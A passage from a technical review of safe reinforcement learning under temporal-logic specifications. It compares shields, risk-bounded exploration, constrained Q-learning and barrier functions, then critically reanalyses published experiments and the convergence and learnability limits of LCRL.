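Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grids, a simulated car, the water tank and the video game *Seaquest*. The shielded agents broke no safety rules and in most cases learned faster than the unshielded ones. The car most resembles the cart, because its position and heading vary continuously. Its shield detects only which walls are within 60 pixels. This is enough because the car moves 3 pixels and can turn 7.5 degrees per step, which lets it turn away from a wall within about 23 pixels. The shielded car never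 crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. For the grids, the designers gave the shield an exact abstraction, which an agent in an unknown environment would not have.

A shield of this kind treats every possible outcome alike, however unlikely. If each move on a grid has a small chance of slipping sideways, no square next to an unsafe one is in W, so the shield keeps the agent off any bridge less than three squares wide. Later shields use probabilities instead. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* is a 2026 paper on this approach, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work on shields for environments with unknown dynamics.

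### Estimating risk from experience

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, use estimated probabilities in place of the game. The method needs finitely many states. The agent starts with a rough belief P_a about how its own actions move it, and it can see the labels of all states within r_o moves. At each step, the program

1. marks every visible state whose labels would send the automaton into a rejecting sink;
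2. uses P_a to compute U_H(s, a), an estimate of the risk of entering a marked state if the agent takes action a and looks H steps ahead;
3. discards every action whose risk reaches a limit p_critical, and keeps only the κ safest of the others;
4. takes the remaining action with the highest value of Q − r_p U_H;
5. observes the result and updates P_a.

As the agent revisits a state, κ grows from 1 and H shrinks from r_o to 1, so the agent is allowed to try more actions where it has more experience. Hasanbeig and colleagues call the permitted set of states and actions the "safe padding".

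The risk estimate is very pessimistic, because it assumes that after action a the agent will head for danger as directly as it can. The limit on this estimate, p_critical, is therefore well above the actual risk it allows. It was 0.82 in the main experiment, where a limit of 0.01 would have kept the agent away from every square with an unsafe neighbour.

Hasanbeig and colleagues also say that the estimate does not depend on the automaton's state, but the first step uses the automaton. In the 2018 rover task, for example, the left-hand target is forbidden until the rover has visited a right-hand one, so a program that reused its estimates across automaton states would be wrong about the left-hand target.

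In that experiment, a robot had to cross a bridge on a slippery grid of 400 squares. It moved as intended 85% of the time and randomly otherwise, although it initially believed every move would succeed. Without the padding, 36.48% of 500 training episodes ended in an unsafe square. With it, none did, and the agent learned the task in 170 episodes instead of 500. Zero violations in 500 independent episodes would still be compatible with a risk of about 0.6% per episode.

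In a Pacman game, the padding reduced the failure rate from 52.69% to 10.77% over 20,000 episodes. The baseline is unreliable, however, because the agent without padding won 47.31% of 20,000 episodes according to the paper's table, but needed 80,000 episodes to win its first game according to the text.

The method gives no bound on the number of violations during training. It guarantees that Q-learning eventually finds the best policy, but only if that policy never uses a blocked action.

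Mitta and colleagues' successor to this method, risk-aware cautious reinforcement learning (RCRL), changes the estimate in two ways. It assumes that the agent will follow up with the safest actions it knows, and it takes account of how little the agent may have seen. For each state and action, the program keeps a count α_j for every possible next state j, made up of a prior value plus the observed moves. The estimated probability of reaching j is α_j divided by the sum of the counts. From these counts the program calculates the mean ρ̄ and approximate variance V of the risk over the next m steps, and then

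Φ = ρ̄ + √( V·C / (1 − C) )

By Cantelli's inequality, the agent can be at least 100 × C per cent confident that the true risk is no higher than Φ. It may take any action with Φ ≤ Φ_max. If no action meets this limit, it takes the one with the lowest mean risk. C falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state, so eventually only the mean risk matters.

### One step near the end of the track

Suppose the cart is at 3.8 metres and rolling slowly to the right, and a sensor shows that the unsafe end begins 0.2 metres ahead. The designer has divided the cart's states into cells because RCRL needs a finite number of states, and each action is a gentle half-second push. The program looks one step ahead with Φ_max = 5% and C = 0.9, so Φ is the mean plus three standard deviations. The counts below are invented for illustration and include the prior.

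| Action | Unsafe outcomes | Safe outcomes | Mean risk | Standard deviation | Φ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push left | 1 | 199 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% | Allow |
| No push | 1 | 49 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 7.9% | Block |
| Push right | 6 | 14 | 30% | 10% | 60% | Block |

The cart therefore has to push left. "No push" has a mean risk well below 5%, but 50 outcomes are too few for the required confidence. The agent can't collect more outcomes while the guard blocks the action, so it has to wait for C to fall. At C = 0.5 the same counts give a Φ of 4.0%, and the guard allows the action.

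With a limit of 1%, the guard would block all three actions, and the cart would push left because that action has the lowest mean risk. This is harmless here because the green region is to the left. In the middle of the track, such a low limit could prevent the cart from ever earning a reward. Every push tilts the pole a little, so if every push exceeds the limit and doing nothing has the lowest mean risk, the cart never sets off.

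A real cart would also need very many counts. Dividing each of its four state variables into 20 intervals gives 160,000 cells, and the agent has to learn the risk of each action separately in every cell.

### When the limit is too strict

Mitta and colleagues encountered this problem on a similar bridge. The robot moved as intended 96% of the time and could see two squares ahead. They tried an uninformative prior that treats all outcomes as equally likely, a weak prior that favours the intended move, and an accurate prior that matches the true probabilities. The table gives averages over ten agents with five actions each.

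| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Bridge crossings | Episodes ending in an unsafe square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| Uninformative | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Weak | 33% | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 |
| Weak | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| Q-learning without a guard | – | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

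With the uninformative prior, the stricter limit raised the share of episodes that ended in an unsafe square from 11% to 28%, and the agent crossed the bridge fewer than 30 times in its first 500 episodes. When the agent first came within sight of danger, every action's estimated risk exceeded the 1% limit, so it picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, that action now had the lowest estimated risk, and the agent repeated it on every later visit. In one run the action was "stay", and the agent stood on the same square until it slipped off.

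The accurate prior led to more violations than the weak one at the same limit. An agent next to an unsafe square has a 1% chance of slipping into it at each step. The accurate prior gives this figure, which is within the limit, so the agent moved alongside unsafe squares. The weak prior puts the chance at 6.25%, so the agent kept its distance.

The limit applies to each decision separately, so the total risk can be much higher. An agent that takes 100 steps with a 1% risk each has a 63% chance of at least one violation. To limit the risk of a whole episode, a designer has to set a much lower limit per step, which makes the guard more likely to block the only route to the reward.

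The right limit also depends on details of the environment. When Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, the weak prior with a 1% limit produced only 17.6 crossings and 14.5 violations in 500 episodes. Raising the limit to 33% gave 444.7 crossings and 38.9 violations. They argue that the guard is working as intended when it blocks a promising but risky action, because safety during learning means the agent may never explore some of the environment.

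Their confidence bound is approximate because it uses estimates of the mean and variance that are reliable only after many visits. Before then, the bound depends heavily on the prior.

### Automaton Constrained Q-Learning

For continuous states, *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (ACQL; Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) trains a neural network to predict danger. ACQL works with formulas that a deterministic Büchi automaton can represent. For each automaton state q, it collects the labels that would lead to a rejecting sink and derives a condition S(q) that must hold while the automaton is in q. The forbidden region can therefore change when the automaton changes state.

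A function c measures how far the current state is from violating S(q), and is negative if the state violates it. One network, Q^r, estimates the return. Another, Q^c, estimates the lowest value that c will take during the rest of the run. In each state the agent takes the action with the highest Q^r among those with Q^c > 0. The training target for Q^c is

γ_c min{ c, Q^c(next state and action) } + (1 − γ_c) c

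with γ_c rising towards 1 during training.

This cannot prevent early violations, because Q^c starts untrained and has to learn from examples of danger. The agent also takes some random actions to explore. Manganaris and colleagues prove that the method converges to the optimal solution if there are finitely many states and actions, but the proof does not cover how many violations happen during training.

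Even a perfect Q^c would allow some risk, because it is an average over runs. If the lowest value of c is +1 in 60% of runs and −1, a violation, in the other 40%, the average is 0.2, which still passes the test. This matters a lot on slippery ground, where actions have unpredictable results, but little where results are predictable.

ACQL's baselines use the simpler protections. CRM-RS, a reward-machine method with counterfactual samples and shaped rewards, ends the episode at a violation. The Logical Options Framework (LOF) learns a separate policy for each subgoal, with a penalty of 1,000 for every unsafe step. Each method trained with five random seeds for 5 million steps, or 5 million per subgoal policy for LOF. The table shows the final policies' success rates on tasks with a safety rule.

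| Robot | Task | ACQL | LOF | CRM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | Reach a goal, always avoid a region | 100% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Point mass | Avoid a region until the first goal, then reach a second | 60% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Point mass | Keep visiting two goals, always avoid a region | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Quadcopter | Reach a goal, always avoid a region | 95% | 15% | 2.5% |
| Quadcopter | Avoid a region until the first goal, then reach a second | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
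| Quadcopter | Keep visiting two goals, always avoid a region | 82.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Four-legged robot | Reach a goal, always avoid a region | 85% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Four-legged robot | Avoid a region until the first goal, then reach a second | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Four-legged robot | Keep visiting two goals, always avoid a region | 77.5% | 0% | 0% |

The comparison with LOF is more informative than the one with CRM-RS. LOF succeeded in 76% to 100% of runs on tasks without a safety rule, so the rule probably caused its failure. CRM-RS also failed most tasks without a safety rule, so its results provide little evidence about whether ending episodes keeps an agent safe.

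ACQL's success rates vary widely between training runs. The 60% average for the point mass has a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points, which is possible only if three of the five seeds succeeded every time and the other two never did. A single training run could therefore have produced either kind of policy.

Manganaris and colleagues also replaced the predicted minimum with the usual sum of future costs, and success on the safety tasks fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. (The main results for these tasks average over 80%, so the ablation may have used different runs.) They then trained a policy for a robot arm in a simulated storage cabinet, so any collisions during training happened in the simulator. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated test runs, and they used it on the physical arm.

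### Barrier functions

A control barrier function uses equations of motion instead of learned predictions. The designer chooses a function h that is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and the guard allows only actions that keep h from falling below zero. *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications* combines this with an LTL reward for systems of the form

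ṡ = f(s) + g(s)a + d(s)

where ṡ is the rate at which the state changes. The functions f and g are known. The disturbance d is unknown, but it must be smooth and always the same in the same state. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate together with its uncertainty, learns d from data during training.

For the right-hand end of the cart's track, h = 4 − x, where x is the position. A force doesn't change the position at once, only the acceleration, so the guard needs a condition on the second derivative of h. With constants chosen for illustration, an exponential barrier function requires

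ḧ + 3ḣ + 2h ≥ 0

When the cart is at 3.8 metres and moving at 0.3 metres per second, h is 0.2 and ḣ is −0.3. Since ḧ is minus the acceleration, the acceleration can be at most 2 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.5, so the cart has to brake by at least 0.5 metres per second squared. If, according to the Gaussian process, the disturbance could be 0.2 to the right, the minimum becomes 0.7. When the actor network outputs weaker braking, the guard increases it to the minimum. Unlike RCRL, the guard doesn't need cells and handles a continuous force directly.

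The agent has to start in the safe set, and some permitted action has to exist at every step. The cart may not always have one, because braking tips the pole forwards. A second barrier function for the pole's angle might require a push in the opposite direction, and then no force would satisfy both.

Frequent corrections also slow learning, because the agent rarely sees the results of its own choices. The method therefore trains the actor to propose safe actions itself, using the corrections and the automaton's record of violations. The paper reports near-perfect success rates and claims that the agent stays safe during training with high probability.

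The earlier *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (Li and Belta, 2019) uses the automaton to supply the reward, define the safe sets for the barrier functions, and select goals for control Lyapunov functions, which steer the agent towards a target. Its logic covers only finite runs, so it could not express the cart's task of shuttling forever.

### What the designer has to supply

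All these methods rely on information that an LCRL agent doesn't have, since it observes only its current state and that state's labels.

| Method | Needed before training | Claim about violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | Every possible outcome of each action, in coarse form | There are none, if the abstraction is right |
| Cautious RL | A rough model of the agent's own moves, and sight of nearby labels | No numerical bound |
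| RCRL | A prior for the agent's moves, and sight of nearby labels | An approximate limit on the risk of the next few steps |
| ACQL | A numerical measure of how close each label is to changing | No bound |
| Barrier functions | Most of the equations of motion, a function h and a safe start | There are none with high probability, if the assumptions hold |

An engineer could supply most of this for the cart. The task description specifies the ends of the track and the angle that counts as a fall, and the equations of a cart with a pole are well known. A rover on unmapped ground is harder to protect, because even a perfect model of its wheels does not include where the craters are. The rover needs a sensor that detects unsafe ground from further away than its stopping distance.

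## Constrained and unconstrained learning compared

An agent that learns from a formula differs from an ordinary learner in several ways. LCRL gives it the automaton's state as memory, a reward based on the accepting sets, and a rule that ends the episode in a rejecting sink. The versions for continuous states also give each automaton state its own networks. If this agent succeeds where an ordinary one fails, any of these differences could be the reason. Some of them don't require logic; for example, a programmer could give an ordinary learner a variable that records which region the cart visited last.

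### What a fair comparison requires

To find out which part matters, an experimenter has to run an ablation, changing one part at a time while keeping the learning algorithm, sensors and amount of training the same.

| Change to the full method | What the change in results measures | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the automaton's state from the agent but keep the reward | The value of memory | Pacman |
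| Replace the automaton's state with a network that learns what to remember | The value of supplying the memory ready-made | A simulated four-legged robot |
| Keep the automaton's state but add or remove rewards for progress | The effect of rare rewards | Several experiments from 2026 |
| Let episodes continue after a violation | The value of the stopping rule | None of the experiments below |

Since the stopping rule leaves the best policy unchanged, the missing test matters mainly for claims about training speed.

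Both policies also have to be evaluated on the same test runs with the same metrics. These should include both satisfaction of the formula and task reward, because using only one favours the agent trained for it.

Many experiments in this field cannot show what a formula adds, because every method compared had one. Examples are the 2018 rover comparison, the tests of Automaton Constrained Q-Learning, and the seven Minecraft tasks, in which an agent collects items on a grid. For the Minecraft tasks, Hasanbeig and colleagues report estimated satisfaction probabilities of 0.991 to 0.995, where the true maximum is 1, but they compared against only LCRL with a Rabin automaton. Among their 29 tasks, they mention an ordinary learner only for Pacman.

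### Pacman

Pacman has to eat two pieces of food, in either order, without ever meeting a ghost:

◇[ (f₁ ∧ ◇f₂) ∨ (f₂ ∧ ◇f₁) ] ∧ □¬g

The smaller board has 729,000 states and the larger one 4,251,000. Hasanbeig and colleagues gave standard Q-learning a positive reward for completing the task and zero otherwise, much as in LCRL, but left out the automaton's state. Standard Q-learning found no policy that satisfied the formula. LCRL's estimate of the satisfaction probability was 0.290 on the smaller board after 80,000 episodes and 0.282 on the larger one after 180,000.

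Since the rewards were alike, memory is the main known difference. If a state contains only the positions of Pacman and the ghosts, it doesn't record which food Pacman has already eaten. Halfway between the two pieces, Pacman should head for f₂ after eating f₁ and for f₁ after eating f₂, but a learner without that record has to give both situations the same value. Two extra bits, one for each piece of food, would solve this problem without LTL. The experiment supports the claim that this task needs memory, but it doesn't show that a formula is the best way to supply it.

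Missing memory may not fully explain the ordinary learner's failure either. In an earlier version of the experiment, the ordinary learner never won. Neither kind of learner gets any reward before its first win, so memory gives no advantage until then. The ordinary learner may have trained for fewer episodes, since Hasanbeig and colleagues don't say how long its training lasted.

They also don't report how often either policy won in fresh games. A direct comparison would count the wins of both policies.

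### Montezuma's Revenge

For *Montezuma's Revenge*, an earlier version of LCRL's experiment used the formula

◇(k ∧ ◇d) ∧ □(d → □d) ∧ □(s → □s)

where k stands for the key, d for the door and s for the rolling skull. The formula tells the agent that the key comes before the door, which a human player can guess from the screen but an ordinary learner has to discover.

The designers also simplified the game. A program located the objects on the screen, which reduced the game to just over 700,000 states, and the agent used only the six actions, out of 18, that have any effect in the first room. A separate small machine tracked the skull's movements, and the learner copied good values from one position of the skull to the others. With this help, the agent opened the door after 10,000 episodes and more than a day of training.

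The journal version kept all 18 actions and used a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network. Hasanbeig and colleagues report that training converged after 400,000 episodes and more than 4,000 minutes. Their automaton has seven states, but the formula above needs only four, so they probably used a more detailed formula.

The usual comparison is with the original deep Q-network, whose published average score on this game is zero. An agent that fetches the key and opens a door earns 400 points, so LCRL got further. But the two setups differ in many ways. The original network learned only from the game's score, while LCRL's agent also received labels for objects in the room and may have trained for much longer.

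The formula's reward is also unlikely to explain the success. The game gives points for picking up the key, whereas LCRL's published rule gives no reward until the whole task is complete, so the ordinary learner had the easier problem in this respect. LCRL's advantage probably comes from something else, such as the labels, the length of training or intermediate rewards that the paper doesn't describe.

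A formula can help an agent through the first room of the game, but later agents did far better without one. Random network distillation, a 2018 method that rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar screens, scored above the human average. Go-Explore, a 2019 method that returns to promising places before exploring further, averaged more than 43,000 points.

### The cart and the rover

For every task in the 2020 experiments, Hasanbeig and colleagues compared modular DDPG with a "stand-alone" DDPG learner that had one pair of networks and no automaton.

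| Task | Stand-alone DDPG | Modular DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Cart: settle in yellow or in green, ◇□y ∨ ◇□g | 100% | 100% |
| Cart: shuttle between yellow and green, never unsafe | 0% | 100% |
| Rover, Melas Chasma: two targets in order, never unsafe | 21.4% | 98.8% |
| Rover, Victoria crater: 12 checkpoints in order, never unsafe | 0% | 100% |

On the first task, the formula did not raise the success rate. The cart needs no memory to settle in one region, because it can drive there and balance the pole.

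The result for shuttling is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't say what reward the stand-alone learner received on the cart tasks. If it was rewarded for being in yellow or green, it would have learned to stay in one of them, with or without memory. The 0% could therefore come from the missing memory, the reward or both.

The rover tasks are a cleaner test because the stand-alone learner and modular DDPG were both rewarded for visiting all the checkpoints in order and penalized for entering unsafe ground. The main remaining differences are the memory and the separate networks.

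The 21.4% success rate on Melas Chasma may mostly reflect where the rover landed. The first targets are on the right of the map and the second ones on the left, so a rover that lands to the right of a suitable first target can complete the task by driving left the whole way, which needs no memory. One that lands in the middle has to drive right and then come back over the same ground. Mapping the successful landing sites would test this explanation.

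Hasanbeig and colleagues give a different explanation. They say that modular DDPG needs fewer samples because each pair of networks trains only on data from its own stage. This is plausible, but they report no sample counts for the stand-alone learner. They also didn't test a single pair of networks with the automaton's state as an extra input, which would separate the effect of memory from that of network structure on these tasks.

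### Can a network learn the memory by itself?

The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes the automaton's state as a minimal memory, but an agent might also learn such a memory from its own history. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) tested this on a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to keep visiting blue and purple landmarks, go to yellow whenever it had been to orange, and avoid a red landmark and a second robot.

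Their agent has no access to the automaton. A predictor network uses the full history so far to estimate the probability that the robot will complete the task later in the run. The actor receives the predictor's internal features along with the robot's current state. The reward is 1 each time the robot completes the task, with nothing for partial progress.

| Learner | Automaton's state supplied | Extra help | Average reward |
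|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-Predictor | No | None | 0.0905 ± 0.0027 |
| CyclER | Yes | Rewards for progress | 0.0724 ± 0.0216 |
| Counterfactual replay | Yes | Copied samples | 0.0566 ± 0.0328 |

The learned memory was very similar to the automaton. A linear classifier identified the automaton's state from the predictor's features with 99.63% accuracy. But learning this memory took time, and Actor-Predictor converged more slowly than both competitors.

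The lead over CyclER is uncertain. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the five training runs, the gap is less than two standard errors. The learners also used different training algorithms, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

A second experiment shows how much the training algorithm can matter. An agent on a grid had to do one errand n times and then another errand n times, for as large an n as possible. No finite automaton can express this rule for unlimited n. Actor-Predictor reached an average of 7.37, while PPO and GRPO, two ordinary learners with the same kind of memory network, reached only about 1. However, Actor-Predictor also gave exponentially greater weight to its best runs, and when Brozovich and colleagues removed that weighting, its score fell to 1.0. They didn't add the weighting to the ordinary learners, so it's unclear how much the predictor contributed.

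### What happens when only the reward changes

Several recent experiments keep the automaton's state and change only the rewards for progress. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a version of LCRL that accounts for its uncertainty about the environment learned to reach three subgoals in order. With rewards for progress, it converged in 75 episodes. Without them, its average satisfaction probability after 75 episodes was only 5.67%. It eventually reached a similar maximum, so the automaton's state was enough to solve the task without these rewards.

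Extra rewards don't always help. In *PlatoLTL*, rewards based on the automaton alone improved results slightly late in training but did not change behaviour qualitatively. *RECREG* (2026) tested two kinds of shaping on a grid with safety rules. For one learner, shaping based on the automaton's cycles made training more stable and led to the best policy, while another automatic method led to a worse one. For a second learner, both kinds of shaping made training collapse to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward.

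Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*, ran one of the clearest ablations on continuous control. They replaced each true-or-false label with a probability. If a label holds when g(s) > 0, its probability is

1 / (1 + exp(−g(s)))

so it rises gradually as the robot approaches the boundary. The automaton's state then becomes a list of probabilities, and the reward changes smoothly with the robot's actions. Two of their learners, SHAC and AHAC, use a simulator that can calculate how a small change in an action would change the reward. The other two, PPO and SAC, learn only from the rewards they receive.

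| Learners | Ordinary automaton reward | Smooth reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and SAC | Often slow or stuck | No observed difference |
| SHAC and AHAC | Mostly worse than PPO and SAC | Close to the best possible, and fast |

Neither change was enough by itself. PPO and SAC gained nothing from the smooth reward, and SHAC and AHAC did badly without it.

In the cart-pole task, the cart had to stay below 10 metres per second and keep returning to the middle of the track, while the tip of the pole reached a low position and then a high one. SHAC and AHAC reached an estimated satisfaction probability above 0.8 within 20 million steps. After 100 million steps, all of SAC's training runs and one of PPO's had learned nothing useful. On a simulated one-legged robot, PPO needed the full 100 million steps to converge, while SHAC and AHAC needed about 20 million.

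When Bozkurt and colleagues then simplified the formulas but kept the same robots, every learner reached a probability above 0.9 in every environment. Most of the difficulty therefore came from the longer formulas rather than from controlling the robots. This counts against the idea that adding a formula generally makes learning easier. SHAC and AHAC are unsuitable for an agent in an unknown environment because they need a simulator that exposes its equations.

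### When the formula conflicts with the task reward

A designer may also care about something the formula leaves out, such as energy use. Shah and colleagues define the ideal policy as the one with the most task reward among those with the highest probability of satisfying the formula. Read literally, this means that any gain in probability, however small, outweighs any loss of task reward. A cart that satisfies its formula with probability 0.9991 would rank above one with probability 0.9990 even if it used ten times as much energy.

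In practice, they maximise a weighted sum

R_π + λV_π

where R_π is the return from the task reward and V_π the return from the formula. Suppose that every policy that isn't the best for the formula falls short of the best V_π by more than ε. The formula then takes priority whenever

λ > (R_max − R_min) / ( ε(1 − γ) )

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest task rewards for a single step. The reason is that the task returns of two policies can differ by at most (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ), while falling short on the formula costs more than λε. If the task reward lies between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1, any λ above 1,000 is enough.

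However, the designer doesn't know ε, and it is often zero for randomised policies because a policy that very rarely departs from the best one falls only slightly short of it. The designer therefore has to find λ by trial and error. The next table shows CyclER's results on the coloured plane at different weights.

| Weight on the formula | Completed rounds | Bonus points |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 100 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
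| λ = 200 | 0.0 | 69.6 |
| λ = 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| λ = 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |
| Formula only, no bonus reward | 2.2 | 27.4 |

The agents' shift from the bonuses to the formula between λ = 200 and λ = 300 probably has more to do with which behaviours they discovered than with a real trade-off between the two goals. CyclER gives a total reward of λ for a complete round, so even at λ = 100 a single round earns more than the 62.7 bonus points. The agents at λ = 100 and λ = 200 therefore missed a behaviour that would have scored higher under their own objective.

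How much task reward CyclER gives up to satisfy the formula depends on which agent it is compared with. In the main experiment, CyclER earned 45.3 bonus points, 56% fewer than the 103.4 earned by the counterfactual-replay agent that ignored the formula, but only 28% fewer than the 62.7 earned by CyclER's own agent at λ = 100. The 103.4 figure has a standard deviation of 76.6, and no agent trained on the bonuses alone, so the highest possible task reward is unknown.

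For an agent that satisfied the formula, including the task reward raised the bonus from 27.4 to 45.3 points. The number of rounds fell from 2.2 to 2.0, which is within the variation between runs.

The other two environments show larger conflicts. In Buttons, the robot can collect bonuses away from its two buttons, and in Zones, it loses points in hazardous places.

| Learner, with task reward | Task reward in Zones | Task reward in Buttons | Completed the formula's rounds? |
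|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | −27.8 ± 4.6 | 30.4 ± 5.6 | Yes |
| Counterfactual replay | −3.8 ± 1.9 | 118.8 ± 143.2 | No |
| TLTL | −4.0 ± 2.2 | 9.6 ± 6.7 | No |
| BHNR | −0.8 ± 0.6 | 35.8 ± 7.9 | No |

In Buttons, CyclER earned 74% less reward than counterfactual replay but only 15% less than BHNR. Counterfactual replay's standard deviation is larger than its average, so a few very successful runs may account for most of its lead over CyclER.

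The Zones result matters for safety because the only agent that satisfied the formula lost about seven times as many points as the counterfactual-replay agent. It did so because the formula left out the hazards, which appeared only in the lower-priority task reward, and a robot that tours all four areas has more chances to cross them. The designer could add "never enter a hazard" to the formula, but a single mistake would then make the whole run a failure, and the agent would earn the reward for completing a round even less often.

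## What can be proved about a learned policy

The experiments so far show how trained agents behaved in particular tests, but someone approving a robot for use needs more than that. The title of Hasanbeig and colleagues' journal paper includes the word "certified", which can refer to three claims that each need separate evidence.

| Claim | Finitely many states | Continuous states with neural networks |
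|---|---|---|
| The policy with the highest return has the highest satisfaction probability | True for a discount factor close enough to 1, if the automaton's state determines the frontier | No general proof |
| Training converges to the policy with the highest return | True in the limit, under conditions on exploration and step sizes | No general proof, and false for some approximators |
| The policy that training produced is safe enough to use | A program can calculate this if the transition probabilities are known | Needs a separate certificate or tests |

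The claim about the best policy is Theorem 1 of the journal paper. Hasanbeig and colleagues state it for general MDPs, but their proof assumes that every run eventually settles into one of finitely many groups of states and keeps revisiting every state in it. This is always true in a finite environment but can fail in a continuous one, as with the proof about the automaton's jumps.

### Convergence with tables and with networks

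For finite environments, Hasanbeig and colleagues rely on the standard convergence theorem for Q-learning. The agent has to try every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes μ also have to shrink at the right speed, so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. (Where the discount factor is 1, the Bellman equation must also have a single solution, which LCRL doesn't ensure.)

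The settings in the journal paper don't appear to meet the condition on step sizes. The paper lists a learning rate μ of 0.9 for every Q-learning experiment and mentions no schedule for reducing it. Suppose a move on slippery ice succeeds 97% of the time, and success is worth 1 and failure 0. With μ fixed at 0.9, one failure cuts an estimate of 1 to 0.1, and the next success raises it to 0.91. The estimate is right on average, but its standard deviation stays at 0.15 however long the agent trains.

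With a neural network, even careful refitting can fail. Take two states and no rewards, so that every true value is zero. The first state always leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. The "network" has one weight w and estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w. If the current weight is w_k, the training target for both states is 2γw_k. The weight that minimises the total squared error

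(w − 2γw_k)² + (2w − 2γw_k)²

is w = 1.2γw_k. With γ = 0.9, the weight grows by 8% at each refit. After 40 refits, the number LCNFQ used in the 2018 rover experiments, the error is almost 22 times its original size. A table of values would have converged to zero on the same data.

This textbook example shows that the convergence proof for tables doesn't extend to networks in general. It doesn't show that LCNFQ diverged on the rover, and the test results suggest that it didn't. Hasanbeig and colleagues acknowledge the gap in the journal paper, writing that convergence guarantees for such methods "are not well developed" and leaving the size of the shortfall out of scope. They put it more strongly in an earlier version, which states that theoretical guarantees are not possible in general for continuous state spaces. There they limited their certificates to finite state spaces and offered only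 experiments for continuous ones.

The journal paper nevertheless concludes that the link between return and probability lets users quantify how safe the learned policy is in any state. That would require accurate values, which are hard to get even in small finite environments.

### Frozen lake

The frozen-lake tasks are a good test because the model checker PRISM can calculate the true maximum satisfaction probability. In the first three tasks, the agent has to reach a region of a slippery grid, and in the last three it has to visit four regions in order while avoiding unsafe ones. Each estimate is the average over ten training runs.

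| Task | Squares | Episodes | LCRL's estimate | True maximum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozen-lake-1 | 120 | 400 | 0.949 | 0.9983 | 0.049 |
| frozen-lake-2 | 400 | 2,000 | 0.971 | 0.9982 | 0.027 |
| frozen-lake-3 | 1,600 | 5,000 | 0.969 | 0.9720 | 0.003 |
| frozen-lake-4 | 120 | 2,000 | 0.846 | 0.9728 | 0.127 |
| frozen-lake-5 | 400 | 7,000 | 0.735 | 0.9722 | 0.237 |
| frozen-lake-6 | 1,600 | 5,000 | 0.947 | 0.9467 | 0.000 |

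Hasanbeig and colleagues describe LCRL's results as comparable to those of model checking. That is fair for the two largest lakes, but on frozen-lake-5 the estimate implies that the best policy fails in 26.5% of runs, when the true figure is 2.8%.

Neither the size of the lake nor the number of episodes predicts the error, and the worst estimate comes from the longest training. An engineer with an unknown environment and no model checker would have only the estimate, and couldn't tell that 0.947 is right but 0.735 is far too low.

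The published error margins don't help either. Hasanbeig and colleagues label them standard errors (0.235 for frozen-lake-5, for example), but in 11 of the 14 benchmark tasks where the true maximum is 1, the estimate plus its margin is exactly 1.000. Standard errors from ten random trials would not produce this pattern. The margins probably measure something else, perhaps the distance from the average to the best possible value.

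A policy can be good even if the agent underestimates its satisfaction probability, because the agent only needs to rank the actions correctly, and it can do that with values that are all too low. A correct estimate at the start doesn't guarantee good choices everywhere else. If the environment is finite and its model is known, the learned policy can be checked directly. Fixing the policy leaves a Markov chain, and PRISM can calculate the policy's satisfaction probability from it. The paper doesn't report this number for any task.

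### Why no amount of data is enough in general

If an action fails with probability p at each step, the chance of no failure in n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ. This tends to zero as n grows, so failure is certain over an infinite run. An agent needs about 3/p tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, because (1 − p)^(3/p) is about 0.05. If p is one in 1,000, that takes 3,000 steps. If p is one in ten million, an agent that has tried the action a million times still has a 90% chance of having seen no failure. Its data would then look the same as data from an action that never fails, even though repeating the action forever satisfies "always safe" with probability 0 rather than 1.

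Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) algorithm exists for a formula if and only if the formula is finitary, which means that some fixed number of steps always decides whether it is true. "Safe now and at the next step" is finitary, but "always safe", "eventually green" and the cart's whole task are not. After N steps, a PAC algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. N may grow polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ, but it may not depend on the transition probabilities, which are unknown.

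Their counterexample for "eventually reach h" consists of two environments. In both, the agent starts in a state g with two actions. One action leads to h with probability p and otherwise stays in g. The other leads to a dead end q with probability p and otherwise stays in g. The environments differ only in which action is which. Until the agent has left g at least once, it has no evidence about which environment it is in, and whatever rule it follows will be right at most half the time in one of them. It follows that

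N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, this is about 2.3/p, slightly less than 3/p because a blind guess is sometimes right. The bound grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed N works for every environment.

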